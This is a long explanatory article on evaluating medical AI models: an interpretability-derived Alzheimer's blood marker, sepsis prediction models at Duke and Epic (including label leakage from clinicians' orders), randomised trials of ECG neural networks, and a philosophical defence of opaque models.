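Goodfire describes the work's main benefit as triage, meaning the model's internals helped researchers decide which idea to test first. This claim is more modest and more convincing than a claim of discovery. Cancer researchers had been using fragment lengths for years, and the team drew on their work when choosing the seven measures. Another group could have calculated the same 2,478 candidates without looking inside Pleiades. But nobody had done so systematically for Alzheimer's, and a laboratory has to choose which of thousands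 of possible signals to test.

Triage also has a statistical advantage. Each extra idea researchers test on the same 25 people raises the chance that one will succeed by luck. If studying the model lets them test fewer ideas, any success is less likely to be luck. Researchers could estimate this benefit by having a second team choose measures from published research alone, then comparing how often each team's choices hold up in new patients.

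Both companies have a commercial interest in the result. Prima Mente is a customer of Goodfire and hopes to turn its work into approved diagnostic tests. Goodfire sells the tools the researchers used, and its sales material makes much stronger claims than the study does. Goodfire's *Uncharted discoveries, unlocked from the models you built* calls the finding "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. It also says that the formula outperformed earlier kinds of marker, without mentioning that the test involved 25 people. The study calls the work an early proof of concept and sets out its limits clearly.

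### How other disease models have fared

Most models that use biological measurements to detect brain disease are never tested on outside data. In *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, Pinto Neto and Pinho (2026) reviewed 264 studies that used data ranging from voice recordings to brain scans. The median accuracy was 95.3%, but only 20 of the studies (7.6%) had tested a model on data from a different cohort, site or dataset. Performance fell in eight of the ten cases where the reviewers could compare a model's results before and after such a test. The reviewers chose well-cited studies, so these figures may not hold for the whole field.

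The median accuracy is surprisingly high, given that the same review reports that specialists diagnose Parkinson's correctly only about 80–84% of the time. Most studies have to use these diagnoses as labels, so 95% accuracy means that the model agrees with doctors' diagnoses, including some that are wrong. It may also mean that a study compared obvious cases with healthy people, which is easier than diagnosing the cases doctors find difficult.

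Research on Alzheimer's has similar problems. *Diagnostic and prognostic multimodal prediction models in Alzheimer's disease* found that eight of eleven studies with external validation reported a lower AUROC on the external data. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* examined a more basic error, leakage, in which information from the test data enters training, for example because scans of the same person appear in both. The 27 studies it rated at low risk of leakage had an average accuracy of 78.5%, and only five of them had used external validation.

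The fragment-length formula has done better than most by this standard, since its AUROC of 0.78 was measured in people outside the training study. But an outside test is an early step towards clinical use. In cancer, where work on such markers is further along, *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* reports that only a limited number of AI-derived biomarkers have gained regulatory authorisation and entered routine use.

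### What would confirm the marker

The easiest improvement would be a larger test. By the Hanley–McNeil formula, about 165 patients and 165 controls would narrow the confidence interval around an AUROC of 0.78 to roughly ±0.05. The researchers should fix the eleven measures and their weights beforehand. *The metastatic spectrum in functional and non-functional NENs*, a review of a group of hormone-related tumours, recommends fixing measures and weights in advance for any marker built from several kinds of molecular data. It also recommends choosing cut-offs in advance and including patients from several institutions.

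Sample handling needs its own experiment. Laboratories could divide each person's blood into several tubes, process them after different delays, and measure how much the score changes. If a few hours' delay changed the score as much as Alzheimer's seemed to, the original result would be in serious doubt. For the main study, they could collect blood from patients and controls at the same clinics and process it without knowing which samples came from patients. Xu, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Blood biomarkers and artificial intelligence*, call for common rules on collection, processing times, centrifuge settings and storage for Alzheimer's blood markers in general.

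A marker can pass these tests and still be of no use to doctors. *Integrating multi-omics with machine learning* adds that a candidate should improve on what doctors already have. In Alzheimer's, they can already measure blood levels of p-tau217, a form of the tau protein that builds up in the disease. This test reached an AUROC of 0.947 in one study of 371 people that Xu and colleagues review. That study seems to have predicted whether people had amyloid, another protein that accumulates in the brain, rather than a diagnosis of Alzheimer's, so 0.947 and 0.78 are not directly comparable, but the protein test would still be hard to improve on. Fragment lengths might be useful if they catch patients whom it misses, which researchers could only find out by measuring both in the same people.

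The trade magazine GEN reports that Pleiades had an 89% success rate in detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, and 97% when combined with protein markers such as p-tau217. GEN does not define success or give the rate for the proteins alone, so the figures do not show how much Pleiades added to the protein markers.

Showing that the marker reflects the disease would take laboratory work. Researchers could check whether brain or immune cells affected by Alzheimer's release shorter fragments than healthy cells do, and from the same regions of the genome. They could also follow people over time to see whether fragment lengths change as the disease develops. According to GEN, Prima Mente is running long-term studies that collect both blood and brain tissue.

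Goodfire says the markers are undergoing experimental validation and a publication will follow, and the study mentions tests in larger cohorts. Pleiades is also being used in SANDBOX, a clinical study at 15 sites in the United Kingdom. A good result there would support the model as a diagnostic tool but would not show that fragment length was the reason for the result. To show that, the researchers would also need to test the eleven-measure formula on the SANDBOX patients.

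## Predicting sepsis without an agreed definition

Doctors have to decide about sepsis within hours, while the researchers who found the Alzheimer's marker can take years to test whether it reflects the disease. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs, and it contributes to about a third of deaths in American hospitals. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, so hospitals want a warning before the signs are obvious. But no single test detects sepsis, nobody fully understands why it develops, and experts disagree about which patients have it.

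### One patient with two onset times

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the American agency that runs public health insurance, grades hospitals on their sepsis care using an older definition. This definition requires two signs of inflammation, such as a temperature above 38 °C or a heart rate above 90, and one sign of a failing organ. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which these signs must occur within six hours of each other, and sepsis begins once the patient meets both conditions.

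Sepsis-3, an international definition from 2016, requires a suspected infection and a rise of at least two points on the SOFA score, which grades how badly the organs are working. Researchers usually have to infer from doctors' orders when someone suspected an infection. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) inferred it from a culture (a laboratory test for microbes) and at least two doses of antibiotics, the first given around the time of the culture order.

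Here is an invented patient who arrives at an emergency department with a urinary infection:

| Time | Event | CMS definition | Sepsis-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Temperature 38.6 °C, heart rate 104 | Two signs of inflammation | No points |
| 13:00 | Blood test shows high lactate | Failing organ, so sepsis begins | No points |
| 14:00 | Doctor orders a culture and starts antibiotics | No change | Suspected infection |
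| 20:00 | Creatinine rises from 0.9 to 2.1 mg/dL | No change | Two points, so sepsis begins |

A model's alarm at 15:00 is two hours late by the CMS definition and five hours early by Sepsis-3, but the doctor has already started treatment by then.

Whether she has sepsis at all can also depend on the definition. She would have had it only under the CMS definition if her kidneys had kept working, and only under Sepsis-3 if she had had no fever and a normal heart rate. If no doctor had suspected an infection, researchers applying Sepsis-3 to her records would have counted her as not having sepsis, however ill she became.

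Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019), in *The Human Body is a Black Box*, cite an exercise in which American sepsis experts reviewed the same cases and often disagreed on the diagnosis. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition (95% confidence interval 5.3–8.8). A model trained on Sepsis-3 could therefore predict hours in advance that a patient will meet the definition, but too late to change treatment.

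Sepsis may also be several diseases. Sendak and colleagues mention a study in which a clustering program divided sepsis patients into four types. The types might have different causes, or they might depend on which measurements the researchers gave the program.

### Why Duke's team left out explanations

Duke University Hospital began building a sepsis model in 2016, after an earlier alert system failed. The old system produced more than 100 pop-ups a day for some high-risk patients, and staff cancelled 86% of its notifications.

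The new system, Sepsis Watch, first uses a Gaussian process to estimate how each vital sign and blood test changed between measurements, which staff take at irregular times. A recurrent neural network, which processes data in sequence, then calculates a risk score. According to *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, the score estimates the chance that a patient will meet Duke's own sepsis criteria within four hours, and the developers built the system using data from 42,000 hospital stays.

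The score updates every hour. A specialist nurse monitors it on an iPad, where patients above 60% appear in red and patients who already meet the criteria appear in black. The nurse phones the emergency doctor about each patient in either group, and the doctor decides whether to treat the patient for sepsis. If so, the nurse uses the app to check that staff complete each step of the treatment.

At the 60% threshold, the positive predictive value was 20%, meaning one in five flagged patients had the predicted sepsis. It would be at least 60% if the score were a well-calibrated probability, so staff could only treat a high score as a reason to look more closely. The number of false alarms was still manageable. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports about seven high-risk patients a day during the pilot, which at 20% would mean five or six unnecessary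 calls.

Sendak and colleagues did not try to explain the scores. One reason was that knowing why a score was high would not change the treatment steps, because CMS expects hospitals to follow a fixed set, called the SEP-1 bundle, whatever the cause of the sepsis. They also asked what would count as a good explanation when experts disagree on how to define sepsis and do not fully understand its biology. More generally, they argued that doctors already use laboratory tests without knowing exactly how the tests work.

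The argument from standard treatment is only partly convincing. The bundle applies once a doctor has decided that a patient has sepsis, and most of the high-risk patients did not have it. Reasons might have helped doctors make that decision. The nurses began supplying reasons themselves, which the designers had not planned. They read the patient's chart before phoning so that they could describe the case and answer questions. Sendak and colleagues concluded that the model's output did not need an explanation but the clinical decision did, and that getting from one to the other took a lot of work. The nurses' reasons were easier to check than an account of the network would have been, because they were facts about the patient.

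### What Duke used instead

The team relied on four main substitutes for explanation, the first of which was local validation. They trained the model on Duke's own patients and tested it on a held-out fifth of them, where it achieved an AUROC of 0.88. On emergency visits from a later six-month period, the AUROC was 0.94. They also reviewed individual cases with doctors, including some the model had got wrong.

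They wrote a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, similar to a drug label, that covers what the model predicts, how well it did in tests and when not to use it. The sheet warns against using the model in intensive care without further evaluation, because the developers had not trained or tested it there. It also says that the model gives no reasons for its scores, and that hospitals should stop using the model if staff raise concerns or its performance deteriorates.

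For three months before the launch, the system ran silently, without affecting patients' care. Four clinicians who had helped design it used this period to learn how it behaved, and later trained others.

Finally, the team registered a clinical trial in advance, set targets and discussed switching the system off if it missed them. A safety board that the team describes as external oversaw the trial. Its members included leading clinical researchers and the chief nursing officer, so it may not have been fully independent of the hospital.

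These measures gave staff reasons to trust the system without understanding the network, but staff still needed experience with it. Sendak and colleagues observed that clinicians may have trusted the model too much early in the pilot and adjusted over time.

DIHI, the institute that built the system, reports in *Sepsis Watch* that the hospital's compliance with the first three hours of the SEP-1 bundle during the pilot was double the average for the previous two years. But the registration, as reproduced by MedPath, lists a single group of 32,003 people and no control group. The pilot also introduced phone calls, treatment tracking and monthly reviews of failures, and these could have raised compliance even if the predictions had been useless.

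It is also unclear how many lives better compliance saves. Rhee, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management*, studied 117,510 patients at 114 hospitals before and after CMS introduced SEP-1. Lactate testing increased immediately, but the combined rate of in-hospital deaths and discharges to hospice did not change. Duke's results show that the hospital carried out more of the recommended steps, which is weaker evidence of benefit to patients than a fall in deaths would be.

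### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a sepsis model in 2018 that hundreds of American hospitals adopted. The model was a form of logistic regression, like the readable models that the pneumonia researchers had chosen. Siwicki reports in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning* that it used 50 variables, including test results, vital signs and medication orders. But the model was proprietary, and outsiders had little information about how well it worked.

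*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%), of which only 843 (12%) involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis (67%).

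Many of those 843 patients were already getting treatment. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. Doctors would have had to examine about 38 flagged patients to find one such patient.

According to TechTarget, Epic replied that the model could have helped those 183 patients. It also said that the researchers had used a low threshold that flagged many patients, and had skipped the fine-tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. The point about tuning is reasonable, but the objection to the threshold is weaker because a higher one would have missed even more cases and left the AUROC unchanged.

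Karandeep Singh, who worked on the Michigan study, attributed the model's poor accuracy to how Epic had labelled sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes, a proxy that varies between hospitals. Epic also set the start of sepsis at the moment when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. In effect, the developers had trained the model to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis.

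### How a model learns that doctors suspect sepsis

A doctor who suspects sepsis usually orders a blood culture, and the order goes into the patient's record. A model that takes the record as input can use the order to predict sepsis.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis. Doctors order cultures for 30 of these 50 and for 57 of the other 950. A model that used only the culture order would put the risk at 34% for patients with a culture (30 of 87) and at 2% for the rest (20 of 913). Its AUROC would be a respectable-looking 0.77, even though the model would contain no information about the body and its alerts would only flag patients whose doctors already suspected a problem. Before anyone ordered a culture, all 1,000 patients would get the same risk estimate and the AUROC would be 0.5.

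Kamran and colleagues tested whether Epic's model had this problem. They used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. For each stay, they noted when doctors first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, doctors placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the definition. They then scored the model three times, leaving out more of the later predictions each time.

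| Predictions included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged stays with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the sepsis definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before the definition and before any of the orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model did no better than flagging stays at random. About 5% of the flagged stays involved sepsis, the same share as among all stays.

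Culture orders seem to have mattered most. When the researchers counted only predictions made before a culture order, the AUROC was 0.53. When they counted only predictions made before an order for fluids, the AUROC was almost unchanged at 0.61. This fits the idea that the model relied on doctors' suspicions, since doctors may order a culture when they strongly suspect sepsis.

The drop may also have occurred because earlier predictions are harder, since the record contains less information. To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUROC of Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, which suggests it did depend on doctors' behaviour, although more than half of its drop might have happened without that dependence.

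Duke's model could have a similar weakness, because its inputs include the drugs that staff have given. The fact sheet gives one AUROC for each test, without separating predictions made before and after doctors acted. This may matter less at Duke, where clinicians believed most failures in sepsis care came from not following up after detection. An alert about a patient whose doctor already suspects sepsis can still prompt a nurse to make sure treatment is complete. Epic, by contrast, had promoted its model as a way to find patients doctors might miss.

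### Whether a readable formula would have exposed the fault

If hospitals had been able to read Epic's formula, they might have noticed that medication orders raised the score. To recognise the danger, they would have needed to understand how hospitals work, but not how sepsis develops. The fault resembles the letters on chest X-rays in this respect.

A model's weight on antibiotic orders doesn't show whether the orders appear in the record before or after someone suspects sepsis. A doctor asked whether the weight agreed with medical knowledge would probably have said yes, because patients on antibiotics are more likely to have a serious infection. The doctor would have had to ask separately about the timing of the orders.

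The formula also would not have revealed the problems with the label. A list of weights doesn't show that the cases came from billing codes, or that the developers dated each one from a clinician's intervention. A short description of the label and inputs would have been more informative than the formula. Even then, hospitals would have needed a test like the one by Kamran and colleagues, which used only the scores and the times of doctors' orders, to learn how much the problem mattered.

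Correcting the formula might not have helped much either. The pneumonia researchers could remove the asthma rule and keep a useful model. But the simple sepsis model did not use orders as inputs, and its predictions before treatment began were still close to chance.

### The revised Epic model

Epic released a second version in 2022. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports that the company changed its definition of sepsis onset, reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. The new version combines many small decision trees, so it is harder to interpret than the old one.

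Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the model on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, using Sepsis-3 as the label. Each system had tuned it to its own past patients. The last two columns are for an alert threshold that catches 60% of cases.

| Health system | AUROC before Sepsis-3 onset | AUROC before clinicians acted | Threshold score | Flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
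| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 0.82 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 35 | 20% |

The small difference between the first two columns is the most important result. Unlike the original, the new model remains fairly accurate when judged only on predictions made before doctors acted. For the cases it caught, the typical warning came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before clinicians showed signs of recognising sepsis. The new model also outperformed the original at every site. Epic changed the label, the inputs, the type of model and the tuning, but did not make the model easier to read. The comparison can't show which of these changes helped most.

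False alarms remain a problem. These scores count whole visits, so the model has many chances to flag each patient. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* argues that most studies of such models do not validate them comprehensively, since many evaluate them only by visit. When Wong, Currey and colleagues evaluated individual predictions, they found that staff would have had to respond to between 21 and 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours. The study also had to exclude 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan because those patients met the definition in their first hour without a blood count, and the model is unreliable without one.

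The label may also have made the model look better than it is. The alerts were live during the study, and Sepsis-3 requires a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompted a doctor to order both, a patient whose organs were failing from another cause could have been labeled as having sepsis, making the alert appear correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this risk but found that sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels, which makes a large effect unlikely.

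Their study did not measure whether patients did better. The evidence on patient outcomes comes from other systems and is mostly observational. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* reports that deaths from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points after two emergency departments introduced a neural network called COMPOSER, though something else may have changed at the same time. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* reports that TREWS, a system tested at five hospitals, was associated with 19% lower mortality among patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed within three hours. But clinicians may confirm an alert sooner when they are less busy or the case is easier to recognise, so the alert may not explain the whole difference.

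### Hospitals without Duke's staff

Duke spent two and a half years on Sepsis Watch. The hospital had machine-learning experts, a full-time innovation team and specialist nurses, and it created a full-time job to support the staff using the system. Connecting the system to the hospital's records took six months of weekly calls with the software supplier. Few hospitals could match the time, staff and technical work involved, though most could copy the fact sheet.

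MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland that treats many poor patients, ran a randomised trial of Epic's first sepsis model in its emergency department. Doctors and pharmacists could see the model's warning for half the patients, who formed the intervention group.

 

These patients received antibiotics almost an hour sooner than patients given usual care, and MetroHealth reports that they also spent more days alive and out of hospital. Epic's director of nursing told Siwicki that the hospital had achieved this without extra resources, though Epic sells the model.

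The result is surprising because the model did so badly at Michigan. Part of the reason may be that its accuracy varied between hospitals. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that it did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The warning also reached pharmacists, which may have sped up treatment for patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis. A randomised trial is still better evidence of benefit than Duke's comparison with earlier years. Staff did not need an explanation of the scores for the warning to help.

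A small hospital can also use a simpler model. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes a 255-bed community hospital that built its own model from six clinical variables, using 10,792 stays, 339 of them with sepsis. The model's AUROC was about 0.85. By the Hanley–McNeil formula, that many cases would give a confidence interval of roughly ±0.03, so a hospital this size has enough patients for a useful local test. The harder part is finding someone who can choose a definition, extract the times of doctors' orders and interpret the results.

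A hospital can also borrow a model from one with more staff. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested Duke's model on records from the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community system. But the team included people from Duke and from Cohere Med, the company that had licensed the model, so the study does not show that a community hospital could have done the testing alone. It also tested only the predictions, not the phone calls and follow-up that accompanied them at Duke.

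Hospitals also have to keep testing the model locally after launch. Piatek reports in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that when COVID-19 arrived, alerts from Epic's first model rose sharply at 24 hospitals, even though they had fewer patients. A hospital with nobody assigned to monitor the model might have noticed only that its staff had begun to ignore the alerts. Hospitals may also not act on a published warning. In August 2025, four years after the first Michigan study, Epic told Wong, Currey and colleagues that more than 100 organisations were still using the original model.

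## Heart tracings, randomised trials and the case for opaque models

MetroHealth's trial suggested that a sepsis warning can help patients even if staff never see the reasons for it. The evidence is stronger for neural networks that read electrocardiograms, the tracings of the heart's electrical activity. Researchers have tested them in several large randomised trials, and in one, fewer patients died when their doctors received the network's warnings.

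### How a network reads a heart tracing

A standard electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's voltage from 12 angles for about ten seconds. At 500 readings a second, each tracing contains 60,000 numbers. A doctor reduces them to a few familiar features, such as the heart rate and the width of the main spike, but a neural network can take the raw numbers as input.

It usually does this with filters, which are short lists of weights that slide along the tracing. If xₜ is the voltage at moment t, a filter with three weights calculates:

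zₜ = w₁xₜ₋₁ + w₂xₜ + w₃xₜ₊₁

A filter with the weights −1, 2 and −1 detects spikes, because it gives 6 at an isolated spike (0, 3, 0) and 0 on a level stretch (3, 3, 3). Training sets the weights. Further layers combine the results of earlier ones, and the last layer produces a probability. This filter is easy to follow, but a real prediction depends on many thousands of weights acting together.

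*Artificial intelligence in electrocardiogram interpretation for cardiovascular diagnosis and risk prediction* (Elhussain, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) reviews 108 studies, more than half of which relied mainly on neural networks. One task for such networks is to detect a low ejection fraction, a sign that the heart is pumping weakly. The ejection fraction is the share of blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that each beat pushes out. Doctors measure it with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan, and cannot reliably judge it from an ECG. A network developed with data from 97,829 patients detected low ejection fraction with an AUROC of 0.93, and 0.92 in a later test on 16,056 patients.

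### Finding weak hearts in primary care

The EAGLE trial, led by Xiaoxi Yao of the Mayo Clinic, tested whether such a network helps doctors find weak hearts earlier. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021) reports that the researchers randomly assigned 120 primary care teams either to receive the network's results or to provide usual care without them. The teams cared for 22,641 adults who had an ECG and no history of heart failure. The network analysed every patient's tracing in both groups.

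*Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* (Barry, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) describes what these clinicians were told. A positive result triggered an email suggesting that they consider an echocardiogram. A report in the patient's record gave the result, a brief description of the algorithm and a phone number for questions. Few clinicians opened the report after reading the email. Those who neither ordered the scan nor gave a reason for declining it received reminders.

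The main outcome was a new diagnosis within 90 days of an ejection fraction of 50% or less. "Flagged" patients are the 6% who had a positive result from the network.

| | Usual care | With the network's results |
|---|---|---|
| New diagnosis, all patients | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| New diagnosis, flagged patients | 14.5% | 19.5% |
| Echocardiogram, all patients | 18.2% | 19.2% |
| Echocardiogram, flagged patients | 38.1% | 49.6% |

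Across all patients, the odds of a diagnosis were 1.32 times as high with the network. The published 95% confidence interval is 1.01–1.61, but the reported p-value of 0.007 would fit a lower limit of about 1.08. Mayo Clinic's *Trial demonstrates early AI-guided detection of heart disease in routine practice* reports five extra diagnoses per 1,000 patients screened.

If every diagnosis came from a scan, about 38% of the flagged patients scanned under usual care had a low ejection fraction, compared with 39% of those scanned in the other group. The emails therefore seem to have worked by getting more flagged patients scanned, and the extra scans found a low ejection fraction about as often as the ones doctors would have ordered anyway.

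Half of the flagged patients still had no scan. Barry and colleagues interviewed 29 clinicians from the five teams that had followed the recommendations most often and the five that had followed them least. Some complained about alerts for patients with known heart disease, or with a more urgent illness such as cancer. Others mentioned the cost of scans and emails that arrived between appointments. Some found the results hard to explain to patients, partly because the network gave no reasons. One was uneasy about phoning a patient to suggest heart failure "because a computer said so". Both groups of teams raised much the same issues.

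EAGLE showed that the network led to earlier diagnoses, but it was not designed to show whether those patients lived longer or felt better.

### An alert that reduced deaths

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, measured deaths directly in a trial of 15,965 patients of 39 doctors at two hospitals in Taiwan. Their network used an ECG to estimate a patient's risk of dying. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, the researchers randomised individual patients, so one doctor could have patients in both groups.

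Doctors received the network's report for patients in the intervention group. If a patient's score was above the 95th percentile of an earlier reference population, the doctors also received a warning that the patient was at high risk of death. About 10% of patients in the emergency department and on the wards scored that high.

Within 90 days, 3.6% of the intervention group and 4.3% of the control group had died (hazard ratio 0.83, 0.70–0.99). That is about one fewer death per 140 patients, though the interval is compatible with anything from one in 80 to one in more than 2,000. The benefit appeared mainly in patients with high-risk tracings (hazard ratio 0.69, 0.53–0.90), who also received more intensive care than similar patients in the control group. In *When medical AI is lifesaving*, Topol had just reviewed 88 randomised trials of medical AI and found none with deaths as the main outcome.

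The reduction in heart deaths among patients with high-risk tracings looks implausibly large. In the intervention group, 0.2% died of heart problems, compared with 2.4% in the control group, a hazard ratio of 0.07 (0.01–0.56). If the groups were equally large, that is roughly two deaths against 19, and an effect estimated from so few deaths can easily be exaggerated. Even if the estimate is accurate, heart deaths account for only about a third of the difference in total deaths between the two groups. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully know how the alert reduced deaths. Several of them may also profit if hospitals outside Taiwan's military system use the algorithm.

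The network's scores correlated most strongly with age, heart rate and the Modified Early Warning Score, a simple sum that nurses can calculate from vital signs. The network had therefore picked up some ordinary signs of serious illness, and perhaps some that doctors would not have noticed.

The network could have made the same kind of error as the pneumonia models, because it also learned from deaths under usual care. But the consequences would be milder, since the Taiwanese alert only prompted extra care and did not send anyone home. Patients wrongly rated as safe would keep their usual treatment, unless the lack of a warning reassured their doctors. The trial counted deaths after doctors had acted on the warnings, so its death figures would include any such harm.

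### Trials from 2025 and 2026

Later trials have mostly confirmed that alerts change what doctors do. Tsai, Lin and colleagues (*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, 2025) looked for weak hearts among 13,631 hospital patients whose doctors were not heart specialists. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled ECGs for Atrial Fibrillation Identification and Enhanced Oral Anticoagulant Adoption* (2025) tested alerts for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can cause strokes. Doctors often treat it with anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots. Boateng and Duong (*Listening to the Heart to Identify Liver Fibrosis*, 2026) review a trial in which Simonetto and colleagues used a network to look for signs of advanced liver disease in the ECGs of 15,596 primary care patients.

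| Outcome | With alerts | Usual care | Effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low ejection fraction diagnosed within 30 days | 1.5% | 1.1% | Hazard ratio 1.50 (1.11–2.03) |
| Anticoagulant prescribed after the network detected atrial fibrillation | 23.3% | 12.0% | Hazard ratio 1.85 (1.11–3.07) |
| Advanced liver disease diagnosed within 180 days | 1.0% | 0.5% | Odds ratio 2.09 (1.22–3.55) |

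None of these trials showed that patients did better. Deaths within 30 days were about equal in the trial by Tsai and colleagues (hazard ratio 1.00, 0.84–1.17). The atrial fibrillation trial found no significant difference in strokes or deaths, but the arrhythmia was detected in only 520 patients, too few to reveal a modest benefit. The liver trial measured only diagnoses.

In the study by Tsai and colleagues, doctors who received the alert found more patients with weak hearts without ordering more scans. Among flagged patients who had a scan, 34% had a low ejection fraction when doctors received the alert, compared with 20% when they didn't. Doctors who received the alert also consulted heart specialists more often, which may have helped them choose whom to scan, but the researchers only decided to compare consultation rates after seeing the data.

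The liver result is the most surprising, since doctors do not use ECGs to look for liver disease. Mayo Clinic's explanation is that scarring raises pressure around the liver, which affects the heart. That may be right, but the network could also have detected signs of obesity or diabetes, which often accompany liver disease. The difference may not matter for finding patients, but it would matter to a researcher who wanted to learn how the liver affects the heart.

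The largest trial, *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026), found no benefit from an AI stethoscope that records heart sounds and a short ECG. It randomly assigned 205 British general practices, with over 1.5 million registered patients, to use the device or continue usual care. The rate of new heart failure diagnoses in practices with the device was 0.94 times the rate under usual care (0.86–1.02). Those practices had 701,933 patients but recorded only 12,725 examinations with the device, so it had little chance to make a difference. According to NDTV's *AI-Enabled Stethoscopes May Boost Diagnosis Of Heart Diseases*, many practices used it less over time because it added extra steps and did not connect well with patient records. Patients examined with the device did receive more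 diagnoses, but doctors had probably chosen patients they already suspected of having heart disease.

### London's argument from incomplete knowledge

The philosopher Alex London gave a general defence of opaque models in 2019. His argument has five steps:

1. People expect experts to justify their decisions by explaining causes. A structural engineer can do this because engineers understand very well what makes a bridge stand or fall.
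2. Medicine often lacks that knowledge. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and the way lithium steadies mood is still uncertain.
3. The causal theories that medicine does have are often wrong. Surgeons long removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer, because they believed that this would prevent the cancer's return. Trials eventually showed that it did not.
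4. Careful testing can establish that a treatment works, or that a diagnosis is accurate, even if nobody has the right theory.
5. A less accurate model misses more illness and sends more healthy people for unnecessary tests.

London concludes that tested accuracy deserves more weight than explanation when doctors know little about causes. He adds that a doctor's judgement is often opaque too, for instance when the doctor has to guess whether a drug will help a patient who differs from the people in the relevant trials.

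The second and third steps are hard to dispute, although one of London's examples is out of date. He cited the failure of every attempt to treat Alzheimer's by attacking amyloid, but newer antibodies that clear amyloid have since slowed the disease modestly. The fourth step depends on what counts as careful testing. Beyond a high AUROC, London wants developers to test a model for the exact decision it will support, on data from varied settings, and then compare it with standard care in trials that measure outcomes important to patients. Lin and colleagues' model has met much of that standard, but most models in this field have not. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* found only 11 prospective clinical trials.

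London also sees the asthma error as a reason to validate models for specific decisions rather than to demand readable ones, and he warns that people may be tempted to mistake a readable model's associations for causes. His account of what went wrong is fair, but the Pittsburgh team discovered the error by reading a rule, and the ideal trial would have been unethical. If researchers cannot test the decision itself, reading the model may be one of the few ways to find such an error.

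### Drugs that corrected the heartbeat and increased deaths

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a good test of how far doctors should trust a plausible mechanism. After a heart attack, people with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, doctors widely prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats, reasonably expecting this to prevent deaths.

The CAST researchers first checked that a drug suppressed each patient's extra beats. They then randomly assigned 1,498 patients to continue with encainide or flecainide or to take a placebo. Although the drugs had suppressed the extra beats, as the theory required, 63 of the 755 patients on them had died after an average of ten months (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

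CAST supports London's claim that a good explanation cannot replace a trial. It also gives reason for caution about most of the ECG trials. Doctors had accepted fewer extra heartbeats as a substitute for fewer deaths, and EAGLE similarly measured diagnoses rather than their effect on patients' health. Early treatment of a weak heart is better supported by evidence than the drugs tested in CAST were, but only a trial that follows patients for longer can show how much the extra diagnoses help.

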